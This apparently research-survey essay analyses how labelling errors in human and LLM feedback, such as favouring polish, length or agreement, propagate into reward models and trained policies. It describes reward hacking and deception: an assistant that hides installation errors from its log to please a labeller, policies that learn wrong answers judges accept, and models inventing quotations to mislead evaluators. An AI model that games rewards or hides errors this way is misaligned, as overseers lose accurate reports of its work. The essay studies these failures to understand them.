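Using an LLM judge doesn't remove the problem. Hou and colleagues gave four LLM judges the same pairs of answers, but not the sources. All four favoured varied citations more strongly than the researchers had, and some, including Gemma and Qwen, also strongly preferred longer answers. An instruction meant to counter this preference for length changed no more than about 3% of the decisions. *Style Outweighs Substance* reports that LLM judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of how well models behave.

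### Agreement with the reader's own view

People reasonably distrust an answer that contradicts what they believe, and on familiar subjects this catches many mistakes. But it also leads a labeller who believes the sky is blue because it reflects the sea to pick the wrong answer. In specialised work, labellers often have expectations about results they cannot check, so a correct but surprising result starts at a disadvantage. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes research in which people placed more trust in models that agreed with them and rated those models as less biased. A labeller who thinks an answer is unbiased has less reason to examine it.

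To see what labellers prefer, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset by 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness. The crowdworkers who labelled the pairs had played the user, so an answer that agreed with the user generally agreed with the labeller. No single feature changed an answer's chances of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthful answers were also more likely to be preferred.

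That analysis could not show whether the agreement was justified. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined the same Anthropic dataset and two others, using an LLM judge to assess how far each answer endorsed the user's claim and whether the claim was valid. The preferred answer was the more agreeable one more often than it was the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in the Anthropic data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries.

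Much of this preference was for agreement with true claims. The datasets diverged on invalid claims about morals or relationships, where the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in the Anthropic data and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the results weaken the simple story that people teach models to flatter because they generally prefer agreement. How strongly people prefer agreement seems to depend heavily on who is judging and what they are told to do. None of the three datasets consists of long technical documents, so they provide little evidence of how strongly a specialist favours a proof that reaches the expected conclusion.

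### When the cues help

The harm a cue does depends on which output it favours as well as on how closely labellers follow it. Suppose that labellers who miss the error choose the more polished output 80% of the time, and let q be the share of pairs in which the flawed output is the more polished one. Then

p = 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q)

The detection rate in these examples stays at 0.2. If polish and correctness usually go together, so that the flawed output is more polished in only 20% of pairs (q = 0.2), p is 0.32 and the labels are right 74% of the time. Labellers who ignored polish and guessed whenever they saw no error would be right 60% of the time. If polish has no connection with correctness, q is 0.5 and relying on polish makes no difference to average accuracy. If the flawed output is more polished in 80% of pairs, accuracy drops to 46%.

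Stylistic features are sometimes a useful sign of quality. Hosking and colleagues also told models to use either simple or complex language, and found factual errors in 25.0% of the simple outputs they checked and 18.6% of the complex ones. Technical language was therefore a mildly good sign in the same experiment, with the same models and tasks, in which confidence was a bad one. LMSYS acknowledges a similar difficulty with its style control. Working through a reasoning problem step by step can make an answer both longer and better, so correcting for length may remove some real merit.

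Voters' preferences can also track ability that voters cannot measure directly. Across the ten chatbots that Huang and colleagues tested, human ratings correlated at 0.73 with progress on 12 capability benchmarks, and controlling for style barely changed this. The exception was competition mathematics, where the correlations for two competitions were 0.10 and −0.30, neither distinguishable from zero with only ten models. The chatbot with the best score on one of these competitions came eighth in the human ratings. It reasoned for so long, hidden from voters, that it sometimes had to be cut off before answering.

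A correlation across models is also limited evidence that voters notice errors in proofs. The better model can win most votes overall because it is better at the many things voters can judge, even if they miss nearly every error in its proofs.

Polish is better evidence of quality in a long specialised document when it takes effort to produce. A person who has written 40 well-organised pages with full references has usually spent weeks on the problem, which is some evidence that the argument holds. A language model can produce the same pages in minutes even if the argument is wrong. Training on the labels can further weaken the connection between polish and correctness, because a model can learn to add polish without fixing the error.

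## What a reward model learns from wrong labels

Developers fit a reward model to all the labels they collect, including the wrong ones. If labellers make mistakes at random, the model's scores distinguish less sharply between outputs, but more labels make up for this. If labellers keep wrongly preferring the same kind of output, the reward model learns to prefer it too, and more labels only strengthen that preference.

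### Random errors flatten the preference curve

Suppose that labellers who made no slips would prefer output A to output B with probability P, and that slips reverse a share e of the labels at random. The recorded preference is then

P′ = (1 − e)P + e(1 − P) = 1/2 + (1 − 2e)(P − 1/2)

If slips flip each label with probability e, they multiply every preference's distance from one half by 1 − 2e. At e = 0.3, a 95% preference for A over B shrinks to 68%, and the Bradley–Terry score gap falls from about 2.9 to 0.75. Most labels favour A as long as e is below 0.5, so a reward model with enough labels still ranks the two correctly.

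The number of labels needed depends heavily on the slip rate e. Slips multiply the signal by 1 − 2e, so the developer has to shrink the random error by the same factor. Because the random error in an average of n labels is proportional to 1/√n, this takes about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels as would be needed without slips.

| Share e of labels reversed at random | Labels needed, compared with no slips |
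|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 times |
| 0.3 | 6 times |
| 0.4 | 25 times |
| 0.45 | 100 times |

*Provably Robust DPO* (2024) derives the same dependence for a version of Direct Preference Optimization that corrects for a known flip rate e. Flips multiply the bound on its error by a factor on the order of 1/(1 − 2e), so keeping the same bound takes on the order of 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels.

The expert who has an hour for each 40-page proof is right 55% of the time, so the error rate e is 0.45. Each label takes the expert two hours and carries roughly a hundredth of the information in an error-free label.

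Experiments confirm that reward models tolerate a good deal of random error. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) reversed 30% of the labels in four public datasets and trained four reward models on each. In 14 of the 16 cases the models kept more than 88% of their best accuracy, and the worst kept 79%. Their predictions moved close to 0.5, as the formula implies, but they mostly still ranked the outputs in the same order. These percentages slightly overstate how well the models did, because guessing is right half the time. If the best accuracy is 70%, guessing would keep 71% of it.

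Training a policy directly on the pairs may be more sensitive to wrong labels. *CompassDPO* (2026) reports that every method tested, including those designed to correct for label noise, got worse when 10%, 20% or 30% of labels were reversed.

### A hidden difference looks like no difference

When labellers split almost evenly between two outputs, the outputs may be about equally good, or one may be much better in a way that is hard to see. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, calls these two cases "hard because close" and "hard because hidden". The Bradley–Terry model assigns a small score gap in both cases. A valid proof that labellers prefer to a worthless one 55% of the time therefore scores only 0.2 higher.

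Xing writes the log-odds of a choice (the score gap that the Bradley–Terry formula would infer from it) as

log-odds = η + βΔ

where Δ is the real difference in quality, β is how much attention the labeller gives to it, and η is a default leaning, such as a taste for a familiar format. Even without any such leaning, the choices depend only on the product βΔ, so they cannot show whether quality differs little or attention is low. The number of labels needed to establish which output is better grows as 1/(β²Δ²), so halving the attention quadruples it.

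Uneven attention can also put outputs in the wrong order even when most labellers are right about every pair. Suppose proof A is valid but uses an unusual method, while proofs B and C follow the standard one. B has a subtle gap, and C has a worse mistake that stands out when a labeller compares B and C line by line. Labellers prefer A to B 52% of the time, A to C 55% and B to C 88%. If they judge each pair equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks the proofs by their overall share of wins, which puts B, with 68%, above the valid proof A, with 53.5%.

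Xing proves that such reversals can occur, and finds cycles in Chatbot Arena votes that are too large to be due to chance. Giving each model a single score cannot reproduce these cycles. Uneven attention would produce them, but differences in voters' tastes could too. In a separate dataset of perceptual comparisons, response times provided information about the size of the difference that the choices alone did not. Preference labels omit response times.

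### Errors that lean one way

Suppose a labeller notices one error in five and otherwise tends to pick the more polished output. When the flawed output is the more polished one, this labeller is right 36% of the time. The table compares majority votes among such labellers with majority votes among two other kinds of labeller, both right more often than chance, when everyone votes independently.

| Labels per pair | Each right 64% of the time | Each right 55% of the time | Each right 36% of the time |
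|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 55% | 36% |
| 11 | 83% | 63% | 17% |
| 101 | 99.8% | 84% | 0.2% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | 99.9% | practically 0% |

In the formula for random slips, the cue-driven labellers' error rate of 0.64 makes 1 − 2e negative, which inverts the preference curve. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows the same effect for labellers who favour agreement. Even with unlimited labels and a reward model that can fit them exactly, the reward leans the same way as the labellers do on average.

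Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that labellers' inconsistency in two real datasets was systematic and favoured one direction. Removing the most inconsistent labellers changed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. These judgements concerned values rather than technical correctness, so they provide little evidence of how strongly errors in labelling proofs favour one direction.

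If we knew that a set of labels was 36% accurate, we could reverse them all to make them 64% accurate. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proposes a training method that does this example by example. The method relies on an estimate of the chance that each label was flipped, which is difficult to make. It gives a label no weight when the estimated chance is 0.5, and can reverse the label when the chance is higher.

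Wrong labels can sometimes be identified from the data alone. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports that the 20% of pairs with the lowest preference strength, roughly those where trained reward models disagreed most with the label, made a new reward model worse, and that reversing their labels made it better. This works for mistakes that clash with the rest of the data. But if most labellers prefer polished proofs over correct ones, the wrong labels fit the general pattern and the few correct labels look like mistakes.

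Other corrections depend on comparison with trusted labels. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) uses a human-labelled set alongside an AI-labelled one and defines bias as any departure from human preferences, so errors that humans also make do not count as bias.

Knowing which prompts are hard would help, but someone would still have to find out which output is better. *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025), an unfinished working paper, considers labels that are biased in an unknown direction on a small set of hard prompts, and calculates that flagging those prompts makes the problem manageable. But the calculation lets the learner see whether each label favoured the truly better output, while a real label records only which output the labeller chose. If labellers mostly choose A, the records are the same whether A is better and they are right or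 B is better and they are wrong.

### Feedback from people who see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a formal account of what training does when labellers are missing information. An AI system produces a sequence of events s with a true value G(s), called its return. The labeller sees only an observation o, such as a log file, and forms a belief B(s | o) about what probably happened. They then compare outputs by the value they expect under that belief:

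G_obs(s) = the average of G(s′) over the events s′ that the labeller thinks could have produced the observation

Standard RLHF assumes that labellers see everything, so given unlimited comparisons, the reward model learns G_obs. Training then favours the policy with the highest average G_obs instead of the highest average G.

The paper's main example is an assistant that installs software on a user's computer. It first installs graphics drivers, which are worth 1. It can then stop or try to install CUDA, a package for running programs on graphics chips. The total becomes 11 if this succeeds and −4 if it fails. The assistant can also run the installation with a command that keeps error messages out of the log. A hidden failure is worth −5, because the user dislikes not being told.

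If only the drivers appear in the log, the labeller cannot tell whether the assistant stopped early or hid a failure. If they think the two are equally likely, they value this log at −2, halfway between 1 and −5, which is better than the −4 they give to a visible failure. If the installation has a 50% chance of success, the assistant's options compare as follows.

| What the assistant does | Average true return | Average return as the labeller sees it |
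|---|---|---|
| Stops after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 3.0 | 4.5 |

Training selects the assistant that hides its errors. The labeller could prevent this only by being more than 83% sure that a log with no errors means a hidden failure. Lang and colleagues call this outcome **deceptive inflation**, meaning that the labeller scores the policy higher than the best policy and overestimates its results by more than the best policy's.

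A suspicious labeller can also lead training to the wrong policy. Suppose the installation succeeds only 10% of the time, and the labeller is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure. The best choice is to stop after installing the drivers, for a return of 1, but the labeller sees no further output and estimates the return at −4.4. Trying the installation with full logging has a true return of −2.5, which the labeller estimates correctly, so training selects it. The assistant then attempts an installation that will probably fail, because the log shows the labeller that nothing is hidden. This is **overjustification**, in which a policy gives up true return so that the labeller underestimates it less. The paper compares it to a doctoral student who spends a weekly meeting going through last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next step.

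Lang and colleagues prove that these are the only two possible failures in their setting when events fully determine what the labeller sees. A policy that looks best but isn't must then show at least one of them when compared with a truly best policy. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, restate the result as an inequality. A policy's evaluation error is the amount by which labellers overrate it. A worse policy can look best only if its evaluation error exceeds the better policy's by at least the true return it loses. In the first example, labellers overrate the hiding assistant by 1.5 and the honest one by 0, a difference that exceeds the loss of 0.5.

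The theory makes the generous assumption that labellers weigh their beliefs sensibly. It also assumes that they don't know how the policy tends to behave. If they reasoned perfectly and knew the policy exactly, they would discount its silent logs correctly, and the gap between apparent and true return would disappear.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) extends the theory to labellers who see the whole output. It describes an output by its features and allows the labeller to be mistaken about which features are present. One example is a labeller who reads a proof in full but isn't competent to judge whether it is correct. By analogy, a proof in which the word "clearly" hides a broken step resembles the suppressed error message, and a proof padded with pages of routine algebra to look careful resembles the needless logging.

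Three papers analyse related problems. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) defines interference as taking an action that leaves a person less informed than another available action would have. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) adapts the economic result that employees put less effort into tasks that are hard to measure, and proves that an AI system will neglect aspects of quality that the evaluation omits. *RLHS* (2025) distinguishes partial observability from cases where labellers see the interaction but mispredict its later consequences. Someone judging a trading strategy is closer to the second case.

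### When the true reward can be recovered

In principle, developers could use what labellers believed to infer what they value. If a labeller approves of a robot hand because they think it is holding the ball, the approval is evidence that they want it to hold the ball. Lang and colleagues ask how much developers could infer this way if they knew the labellers' beliefs exactly and had unlimited comparisons.

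The choices reveal only the average value of the events that a labeller has in mind on seeing each observation. If two sets of values give the same averages for every observation, they predict the same choices, and no amount of data can separate them. The paper calls this remaining uncertainty the ambiguity. In its notation, Γ turns a reward for each state into a return for each sequence of events, and B turns those returns into the averages the labeller acts on. The ambiguity is

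ker B ∩ im Γ

that is, all the changes to the returns that some reward function could produce and that leave every average the same. Developers can recover the true return, up to a constant, exactly when this set contains only zero.

In the CUDA example, more than one reward function fits the labels. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so only the average value of the two kinds of success can be inferred from the labeller's choices. A reward function that places an enormous value on success with errors suppressed, and a correspondingly low one on ordinary success, fits the labels perfectly and rewards hiding errors. In simulations of four cases, taking the labeller's beliefs into account led to the best policy in three, one of them by luck. In the 50% case above, the assistant still hid its errors.

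Lang and Forré show how one extra example can remove the ambiguity. A labeller judges four pieces of code and misses a security vulnerability in one of them. Since the labeller never believes they are looking at a vulnerability, developers can't tell from the feedback how bad the labeller thinks vulnerabilities are, and a reward function that gives extra credit for them fits just as well. If the labeller also judges a fifth piece of code and notices a vulnerability in it, developers can learn from that feedback how much the labeller dislikes vulnerabilities. They can then recover the true reward function, even though the labeller still misses the first vulnerability.

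This is encouraging because labellers can spot mistakes in short proofs, and the same dislike of mistakes applies to long ones. But the method also requires developers to know what each labeller believed and which features each output really has. For a long proof, those features include whether it is correct, which nobody had the time or money to check. Lang and Forré suggest that the internal representations of large AI models could supply this information, but leave testing to future work. Li and colleagues object that specifying beliefs by hand does not extend to tasks in free-form language.

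### How a cue learned on easy prompts reaches hard ones

Everyday answers take less work to judge than proofs, so a developer who wants one reward model for every request will probably have far more labels for everyday answers. The model scores both with the same parameters. If longer, tidier answers usually win on everyday prompts, training can lower the loss by raising the score of long, tidy text in general, and the loss doesn't limit this to the prompts where it was justified. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) call such features prompt-independent shortcuts and report that reward models often rely too much on length and an overly agreeable tone.

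Xing's formula shows how a shortcut that does little harm on easy prompts can reverse the preference on hard ones. Suppose a correct, plain answer is better than a wrong, polished one by Δ = 2, and labellers have a fixed bias of 0.5 towards polish. On an easy prompt, they give quality full weight (β = 1), so the log-odds of preferring the correct answer are 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, and it wins 82% of the time. On a hard prompt, where β is 0.1, the log-odds are 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, and the correct answer wins 43% of the time. A fixed bias like this can fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, so a good fit does not rule it out.

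A reward model can learn to favour polished proofs even if no labeller ever judged a proof. If it can't tell a valid proof from an invalid one, it ranks the more polished one higher. Labellers with a leaning of 0.5 towards polish would pick the more polished of two otherwise equal outputs 62% of the time, but a reward model with the same leaning scores that output higher every time.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) provides some evidence that reward models depart from human judgement in this way. It tested models trained to predict preferences on pairs of answers constructed to differ in a single stylistic feature, and the models contradicted the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. In the training data, these features appeared at different rates in chosen and rejected answers, so a model could use them to predict the label.

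A reward model can learn to favour a cue that nobody wanted it to favour. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) reports experiments in which a language model labelled answers guided by a written constitution that discourages flattery. The reward fitted to those labels still gave flattery a positive weight.

Testing a reward model on more examples like its training data may not reveal the harm done by wrong labels. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) compared reward models trained with and without labelling errors. The model trained with errors was closer to the true reward on the kind of behaviour seen in training, but further from it on the behaviour that reinforcement learning went on to produce.

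None of these experiments trained a reward model on everyday requests and then tested it on long proofs. The mechanism is well supported, but we can only infer how strongly a cue carries over to such documents.

### Can a reward model be more accurate than its labellers?

If labellers' mistakes are random, a reward model can judge better than any of the people who trained it. It is trained on thousands of labels, while each labeller sees only a few, so individual mistakes can average out. For example, if labellers are right 64% of the time and their mistakes follow no pattern, a model that learns what the correct choices have in common can be right almost always, although it will match new labels only 64% of the time.

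When labellers also follow a cue such as polish, averaging their labels can either correct their errors or reinforce them. Suppose they notice the decisive error with probability d, and otherwise pick the more polished output 80% of the time. The flawed output is the more polished one in half of the pairs. In the best case, the reward model has unlimited labels and can detect both polish and errors.

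| Detection rate d | Accuracy of the labellers | Accuracy of the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 70% | 100% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 100% |

At d = 0.2, labellers choose a polished, flawed output over a plain, sound one 64% of the time, and a polished, sound output over a plain, flawed one 84% of the time. The scores that reproduce both figures weight polish at 1.12 and soundness at 0.54. The reward model therefore always ranks the more polished output first, which is right in half of the pairs. Individual labellers sometimes notice the flaw and choose the plain, sound output, but averaging removes these correct choices along with careless mistakes.

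Above a detection rate of 0.375, labellers choose the sound output more often than not even when the flawed one is more polished, so averaging removes the influence of polish on the ranking. A reward model that could not detect the error at all would stay at 50% accuracy whatever the labellers noticed. One built on a strong language model may detect errors that its labellers miss, but the labels still determine how much weight it gives those errors.

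Results on competition mathematics seem to support the optimistic reply. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on 5,000 mathematics problems. They scored its answers either with a program that compared them with the known solution or with a reward model trained on preferences. On a test of 500 problems, the model's score rose from 71.6% to 79.8% with the program and to 78.8% with the reward model. On harder competition problems, it scored 14.3% with the program and 12.5% with the reward model.

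The reward model never saw a correct solution, so Yin and colleagues suggest that it may have learned something about correctness. But training the language model on ordinary chat prompts with the same reward model raised its score on the 500 problems to 79.2%. So some of the improvement may come from bringing out abilities the language model already had, rather than from the reward model judging mathematics accurately. The tests also marked only the final answer, so they do not show whether the reward model could find a broken step in a long proof.

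## What training on such labels does to a model's outputs

A flawed reward model does harm only when developers use its scores. They can generate several outputs and keep the one that scores highest, or train the policy to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Both methods select for high scores, and an output can score well because it is good or because its faults go unnoticed.

### Picking the best-looking output

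Treat an output's apparent quality, meaning how good it looks to the labeller, as its true quality plus an error:

apparent quality = true quality + error

Suppose that both parts follow a normal distribution with an average of zero and are independent of each other. True quality has a standard deviation of 1, and the error has a standard deviation of σ_e. A developer generates n outputs and keeps the best-looking one. If m is the average value of the largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution (about 2.51 when n is 100), the winner has on average

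apparent quality = m × √(1 + σ_e²)

true quality = m / √(1 + σ_e²)

| Outputs to choose from | Apparent quality, σ_e = 1 | True quality, σ_e = 1 | Apparent quality, σ_e = 3 | True quality, σ_e = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 4.87 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 7.93 | 0.79 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 10.25 | 1.03 |

Choosing the best of 100 outputs with a perfect judge would raise true quality by 2.51 units. When the standard deviation of the judge's error, σ_e, is 1, true quality rises by 1.77 units, half of the apparent gain. When σ_e is 3, true quality rises by 0.79 units and apparent quality by 7.93, so nine-tenths of the apparent gain is error. Increasing the number of outputs from 100 to 1,000 then adds 2.3 units of apparent quality and 0.23 of true quality.

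The error is large when labellers can check little of what decides the quality, as with a 40-page proof.

Training can have a larger effect than choosing from a batch because it changes what the model produces next. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use an idealised form of training that weights the probability of each output by e^(βr), where r is the reward score. β is larger when the penalty for drifting from the starting model is weaker. Suppose one in ten of the starting model's proofs uses the word "clearly" in place of an argument for its hardest step, and this adds 1 to the score. After training, such proofs make up 45% of the outputs if β is 2 and 86% if β is 4.

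According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, the first small step of training makes a model agree with the user's beliefs more often if, among the starting model's outputs, those that agree tend to earn a higher learned reward. By the same reasoning, that step makes the word "clearly" more common if outputs containing it tend to earn a higher learned reward.

### When true quality falls outright

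In the calculation above, stronger selection always improves true quality, if only slightly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves that this holds whenever quality and error are independent and normally distributed. If true quality falls as selection gets stronger, at least one of those assumptions is false.

The features that make an output look better may also make it worse. A model that fills a proof with routine algebra leaves less room for the difficult case. Let ρ be the correlation between true quality and the labeller's error, and let σ_e be the standard deviation of that error, in units of the standard deviation of true quality. Selecting the best-looking outputs lowers true quality when ρ is below −1/σ_e. If σ_e is 3 and ρ is −0.5, the best-looking of 100 outputs appears 6.6 units better than average but is 0.47 units worse.

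Choosing the best-looking output from a larger batch can also lower true quality when a rare trick makes outputs look much better than they are. Suppose σ_e is 1, and one output in 1,000 contains a trick that adds 10 to its apparent quality but takes 2 off its true quality. On average, the true quality of the best-looking of 10 outputs is 1.06 units above that of a typical output, and for the best-looking of 100 it is 1.42 units above. For the best-looking of 1,000 it is 0.30 units below, because 63% of batches that size contain the trick. A developer who tested the method only on small batches would see quality improve and miss the later fall.

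### Over-optimised reward models

Gao and colleagues measured such a rise and fall at OpenAI in 2022. They could not afford enough human labels, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as true quality. They labelled pairs of outputs with this model and trained smaller reward models on those labels. Then they selected outputs, or trained policies, to score well on a smaller model, and tracked the large model's scores for the resulting outputs.

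The large model's score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept climbing. The researchers described the curves with two formulas:

picking the best of n outputs: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in the large model's score, and α and β are constants fitted to each reward model. The distance d measures how far the outputs have moved from those of the starting model, and is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) under the first formula and falls to zero at twice that distance.

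Larger reward models and more labels gave better results. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model had the same effect as stopping the training early, so it gave no improvement, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. They attribute the fall in quality mainly to outputs unlike any in the labelled data. For example, if longer answers were always better among the labelled examples, the reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

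The labels in this experiment were correct by definition, because the large model's judgements counted as the truth. The paper acknowledges that it leaves out the further problem of labellers choosing outputs that only appear to be what they want.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends these results and reports over-optimisation in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's verdicts in place of true quality. Correcting for length did not eliminate the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

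Aouad and colleagues worked out how much additional labels help. If M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence, the achievable gain in true quality grows roughly as

√( min(log M, K) )

Their largest experiment used 300,000 comparisons and their smallest 600. This 500-fold increase in the number of labels, M, raises √(log M) by only 40%. The formula also implies that the amount developers should let a policy drift grows only with the logarithm of M. It still fit well when about a third of the labels were reversed at random, but it may not hold when labellers consistently prefer the wrong output.

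### Training against an LLM judge

Some of the clearest recent evidence comes from school mathematics problems with known answers, which let researchers check a judge's verdicts throughout training. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a 4-billion-parameter language model answered such problems, judged its own answers without seeing the solutions, and trained on those judgements. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that was correct stayed at about 20%.

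The number of wrong answers barely changed, but they became harder to detect. The original judge, with its parameters frozen, accepted 65% of the model's wrong answers before the training and 89% afterwards. The wrong answers it accepted became shorter and tidier. Judges from other companies also accepted more wrong answers, and a panel of three still accepted 55% of them, even though all three judges had to agree. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by about three points and the gap between the judge's verdicts and the truth did not grow.

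Zhou had made the model answer without working through the problem, to keep its accuracy low. This matters because the gap has a ceiling:

share accepted − share correct ≤ 1 − share correct

The gap can be up to 80 points for a model that is right 20% of the time, but at most 10 for one that is right 90% of the time. When Zhou let the models reason step by step, they were right 76 to 88% of the time before this training, and the gap was 9 to 13 points. So the danger depends more on how often the model is wrong than on how hard the subject is, and it shrinks as models improve.

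Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, paired two small policies with judges of different sizes and families, in 12 combinations. No combination improved accuracy on new problems by more than four points. In the worst case, one policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 2%, while the share of its answers that its judge accepted rose from 62% to practically all. With the strongest judge, the same policy's accuracy stayed at 33%, though that judge also came to accept more answers. It accepted one answer from the other policy in which every step was right except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31.

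Better judges limited the damage in Wang's experiments but produced little improvement. The policies themselves may partly explain why. When Wang rewarded correct answers directly, the larger policy gained about five points, but the smaller one showed no detectable gain.

A judge may become less accurate during training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports a baseline experiment with ordinary training on AI feedback, in which the judge's verdicts became steadily less accurate as the policy learned to produce wrong answers that the judge would accept. Developers who measure a judge's accuracy only before training may therefore overestimate how well it will guide the policy.

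Labels that wrongly reject good work may also teach a model to stop attempting it. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) studies models that can decline to answer and are trained on a judge's rewards. On new questions, the models answered about as often as the rewards had taught them to and gave up on the same kinds of question, but they showed almost none of the judge's knowledge of which answers were right. As few as 12 rejected answers could make a model stop answering a whole category of questions, although it still gave the answers when the researchers kept it from refusing. A model might similarly abandon a valid but unfamiliar method of proof if labellers kept marking it down.

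### A test with human evaluators

Wen and colleagues tested whether training would produce outputs that fool people, not just reward models. They chose two tasks whose answers are known but hard to check quickly.

In the reading task, a model answered a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had the passage and three minutes to decide which option was right. In the programming task, ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run tests on it. The evaluators judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which, and earned more for correct verdicts. They judged each output on its own, whereas preference labellers compare two, but both depend on noticing errors.

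The researchers trained one version of the reading model with a general reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena, and another with a reward model trained on people's judgements of arguments about such passages. The programming model earned its reward if its program passed the two simplest tests available for the problem. This imitated the evaluators, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

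| Setting | Change in human approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after training | Wrong outputs approved, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three settings, and with the general reward it fell by 1.8 points. A developer who relied on the evaluators would have seen progress in all three. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators ended up wrong on 58.5% of two-option questions, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

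The evaluators were no less careful with the trained models' outputs. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both times, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, up from 540). But training had changed the outputs. The trained reading model invented more convincing quotations and statistics and kept its arguments consistent, whereas the earlier version sometimes started by defending one option and finished by defending the other. The trained programming model wrote more tangled code, which made its mistakes harder to find by reading. For one problem, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

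Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding correct outputs. Those models became more accurate, and the share of wrong outputs that evaluators approved rose much less than in the main experiments. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the misleading outputs.

### The failed replication

Wen and colleagues attributed their results to standard training. Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll, who had set out to build on the research, examined the code and concluded that the training was far from standard.

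During training, the reading model received only the first 482 tokens of each story, less than a tenth of the average length. Fluri, Chandna and Carroll had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and it classified most of the shortened ones as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward models received only the question, the two options and the argument, so they could reward an argument for sounding convincing but could not check it against the story. The paper had mentioned neither restriction.

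Under these conditions, the model could learn little except how to argue. In the original experiment, accuracy fell from about 52% to about 50%, the level expected from guessing. When Fluri, Chandna and Carroll ran the original code with the general reward, the reward again rose while accuracy fell slightly. Their trained model chose the same option about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others.

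They then gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, switched to a newer model that could read that much text, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy was much lower, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The newer model or the reasoning step must therefore have made some of the difference.

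The replication covered one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study, so it cannot show whether people would have found the corrected model's wrong answers more convincing. For the programming task, the researchers found that about 30% of the problem descriptions had been cut off because they were too long. They did not rerun the experiment, but said they would be somewhat surprised if the truncation accounted for most of the effect.

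The original authors replied that shortening texts is common in widely used training software, and that many companies cannot afford to train on long ones. They said they deliberately withheld the story from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long article. Fluri, Chandna and Carroll objected that the judges in the earlier research behind this design had other ways to check an argument. The original authors stand by their claim that the misleading behaviour was unintended, but accept that people may disagree about what counts as unintended.

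The human results still hold for the models that Wen and colleagues trained. Their evaluators could see the whole passage and still approved 70% of the wrong answers. The replication casts doubt on how often ordinary training would produce such a model. The original reading experiment is better evidence about a special case than about ordinary training. In that case, the policy cannot find the right answer and the reward model cannot check it. Some long specialised documents come close to this, but a policy that can work out the right answer can also earn the reward by giving it.

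Fluri, Chandna and Carroll do not dispute that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead. Carroll had already co-led a study showing that training on user feedback can do so.

### Training on users' ratings

Companies can also train models on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that chatbot users give. These ratings cost nothing and come from people who want a useful answer. But users tend to rate an answer before seeing its consequences, and they often cannot see what the model did to produce it.

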